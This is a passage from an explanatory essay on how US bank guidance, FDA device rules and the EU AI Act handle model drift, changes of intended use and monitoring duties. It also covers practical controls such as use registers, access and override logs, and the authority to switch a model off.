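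The largest change is probably in how the guidance is enforced. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new text, states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for not complying with it. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's version adds that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, which would usually be after something has gone wrong.

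There is a fair case for the revision, since a small bank with one bought-in scorecard doesn't need the same programme as a bank with hundreds of models. The OCC had already said in 2025 that its guidance did not require yearly validation at community banks. A fixed yearly interval is also somewhat arbitrary, since it is too long for fraud models and perhaps too short for a stable mortgage model. But a yearly review can catch problems in models nobody is worried about, which are the ones most likely to need it.

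The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing too fast. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), objects that bankers have to sort out those risks themselves. In June 2026, however, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources as saying that examiners were asking banks about "kill switches" and about how the banks keep systems from exceeding their task.

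The OCC then published a framework for its examiners on 4 November. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), examiners may look at, among other things, permitted uses, records that allow a bank to reconstruct important actions, and procedures for suspending a system. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, and that ordinary, non-generative models remain under the April guidance.

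Explanations have a small role in the bank guidance. The 2026 text mentions interpretability measures as one way to check a model's design when its theory is hard to evaluate directly, and comparison with other models as another. Outcomes analysis covers performance. This division fits the evidence from the earlier experiments quite well.

A different law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the main reasons or say how to get them. These reasons help an applicant whose debts the bank recorded wrongly. But like other explanations of a fixed model's outputs, they can't reveal concept drift.

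### The EU's definition of purpose

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits, and many AI medical devices. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system. Epic would be a provider and a hospital that uses its model a deployer, while a city that builds and uses its own welfare model is both.

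Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because sales material counts, a company can't advertise a broad use and then claim a narrow one in the manual. The article also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers must assess the risks of both the intended use and this misuse.

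This goes further than the US rules on devices. If judges are likely to use a score in a probation file, the developer has to consider what happens when they do, and can't just print "not for sentencing" on the score.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties, including testing, documentation and risk management. This would apply to a company that buys a general program for summarising documents, which isn't high-risk, and sets it up to rank job applicants, which is. The original provider has to cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

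The text is less clear when the system was high-risk from the start. A deployer also becomes a provider by making a "substantial modification", which is defined to include changes to a system that alter its intended purpose. It is debatable whether this covers the rental agency from the earlier example, which used the credit model's score for another purpose without changing the model. The agency would at least violate Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the instructions for use.

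### Who monitors under the EU Act

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and to ensure that any inputs they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

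Article 72 requires providers to run their own monitoring system. Throughout an AI system's life, they must collect and analyse data on its performance, from deployers or other sources, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Dividing monitoring between providers and deployers makes sense because the provider knows the model and the deployer usually has the outcomes. But a provider with 300 hospital customers can measure drift only if enough of them send back usable records, and under the Act deployers "may" provide such data and must inform the provider only "where relevant".

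For systems that keep learning in use, the Act has a counterpart to the American change plan. Changes that the provider determined in advance and had assessed at the outset don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must then explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Most medical AI is high-risk under product law rather than through the list, so a hospital patient would usually not have this right.

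An explanation of the system's *role* covers what people did with the output, unlike the attributions and rule lists in earlier sections. Someone who learns that a score meant for loans was used to decide her application for a flat has discovered a change of use, which she could not have learned from any description of the model. But she has to ask for this explanation, so she must first know that a system was involved. Article 26 helps by requiring deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Such a notice would have helped Rotterdam's welfare recipients.

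The high-risk duties in Articles 25 and 26 are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. That is hard to dispute, but the delay leaves welfare and credit models without these duties for 16 more months.

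A transitional rule in Article 111 matters even more for drift because it largely exempts high-risk systems already in service on the starting date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities get extra time but must eventually comply. A private lender could therefore keep an old credit model outside these duties by never changing it significantly, and a model that nobody updates is the most exposed to drift.

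### How much worse a model may get

The three sets of rules respond differently to the same event. The table applies them to the kinds of change in the earlier examples.

| Change | US medical devices | US banks, 2026 guidance | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, different outcomes | Manufacturer responds to complaints and injury reports | Bank compares predictions with outcomes, against limits it sets itself | Provider analyses performance data; deployer suspends use if health, safety or rights are at risk |
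| New kinds of cases | Manufacturer may retrain under an authorised change plan | Bank monitors changes in clients and markets | Deployer keeps the inputs it controls representative |
| New use | Doctor may go ahead; manufacturer may not promote it | Bank considers further analysis and reviews its controls | Deployer breaches the instructions and may become the provider |

A model that wrongly refuses thousands of good borrowers may get little attention under the bank guidance, which is about losses to the bank. The EU duty to suspend is about harm to people, so it may not apply to a model that only loses the bank money.

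None of these texts sets a number for how far a model's performance may decline before someone must act. The 2026 bank guidance refers to performance that "deviates meaningfully" from expectations, the EU Act refers to a "reason to consider" that there is a risk, and the FDA is still asking the question. A single number for all models would make no sense, because a drop of five percentage points in sensitivity means something different for sepsis than for card fraud. But an organisation that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can choose one that does not require it to act. The 2011 letter's phrase "predetermined thresholds of acceptability" is a decent answer, because it leaves the number to the bank but requires the bank to write it down first.

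Regulators don't yet agree on what counts as drift either. A group of experts convened by the UK's medical regulator found no unified framework for assessing it. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's view that drift should be judged by its speed, size, cause and impact. The paper classes a change in a model's decision threshold as concept drift, while the FDA's request uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. A manufacturer that reports concept drift in both countries should therefore define the term.

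In a test of an AI system for breast cancer screening on past images, a software update to the mammography machines slightly altered the pictures, and the share of women the system would have recalled for further tests tripled. The AI system, its purpose and the women had not changed. A statement of intended use could have prevented this only if it listed the scanner's software version. Counting recalls daily would have revealed the problem almost at once, without waiting for diagnoses.

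### Controls on use

The rules leave most of the practical work to the organisation. One common control is a written statement of what a model should not be used for, often in a model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model. The format includes sections on intended use, test results and ethical considerations.

In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) searched model cards and similar files on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models, and analysed 265 documents that discussed ethics. The documents often restricted use and described possible harms, but they rarely explained how to reduce those harms, and the advice they did give tended to be too vague to follow. Many projects had copied the same passages from each other.

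The researchers first searched the cards of 1,869 popular Hugging Face models for keywords, which picked out 656. A check of a sample suggested that about 36% of those were false hits, which leaves roughly 420 cards, or 22%, that discussed ethics at all. The models were open-source, and most aren't used to make decisions about people, so a bank's internal documents may be better. The study also didn't test whether anyone obeys a restriction. The *Loomis* case is discouraging on this point, since the judge cited COMPAS scores from a report that warned against using them for that purpose.

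A register of approved uses provides a list to check actual use against, and it works best alongside an access log. Under the 2011 bank guidance, the register should record each model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, who is responsible and how long the model should remain valid. In an invented example, a bank's log shows 40,000 requests for credit scores in a month, of which 38,000 came from the loan department, 1,400 from debt collection and 600 from an outside rental agency. If the register lists only the first two, the agency's 600 requests need an explanation. This check would catch a score's gradual spread to new users, unless people pass scores on in a spreadsheet.

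A log of how staff act on scores shows when they override the model. Under the FDIC's text, a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, is a sign that the model needs work. In another invented case, loan officers approve 150 people whom the model would refuse because it predicts a 20% risk of default. If only 6 of them (4%) default, the model is probably too strict for people like them, although the officers may also have picked the safest applicants in that group. An override rate near zero is also worth checking, since it could mean either that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading the files, as may have happened with the nominations in Rotterdam.

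Such logs need to be kept long enough to compare them with outcomes. The EU AI Act sets a general minimum of six months, which would be enough for sepsis predictions but too short for a three-year loan. Financial law may require banks to keep records for longer, but an employer that uses a model to select staff could delete the log before anyone knows how the recruits have performed.

Software can also refuse inputs outside the range on which the developers tested the model. This would stop the nodule program from scoring a child's X-ray, if the recorded age is correct. As with the FICO data, the limit is hard to set, because a strict one would reject many ordinary applicants. The 2011 bank guidance recommended the milder step of watching for cases near the limits within which a model works well.

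Finally, somebody needs the authority to switch the model off. The EU Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can stop it. The best evidence that this works is from Michigan, where a hospital committee turned off the sepsis alerts within weeks of the first COVID-19 patient, and staff could go back to ordinary clinical judgement. A bank that receives 10,000 card payments a minute can't fall back on human judgement, so it can rely on switching its model off only if an older model or a simple set of rules is ready to take over and somebody has tested the changeover.

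The evidence for all these controls is thin, mostly single cases and sensible-sounding advice from regulators. None of the studies above compares organisations that have a register or an off switch with similar ones that don't.

### Objections about cost

Businesses object that monitoring duties can also cause harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking devices by autonomy and consequences, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and AI companies, among others, so it has an interest in light rules. It does concede that a framework can be too lenient as well as too strict.

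The concern about cost is most convincing for small users. A rural hospital has too few sepsis cases to estimate a model's performance precisely, so making every such hospital validate every model each year would add a lot of paperwork without showing much about how well the models work. Article 72 could encourage vendors to pool the results of many small hospitals instead, if deployers send in their data.

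The same objection applies much less to a register, an access log or a daily count of alerts. These require no outcome labels and very little statistical work, and a small hospital can keep them as easily as a large one.
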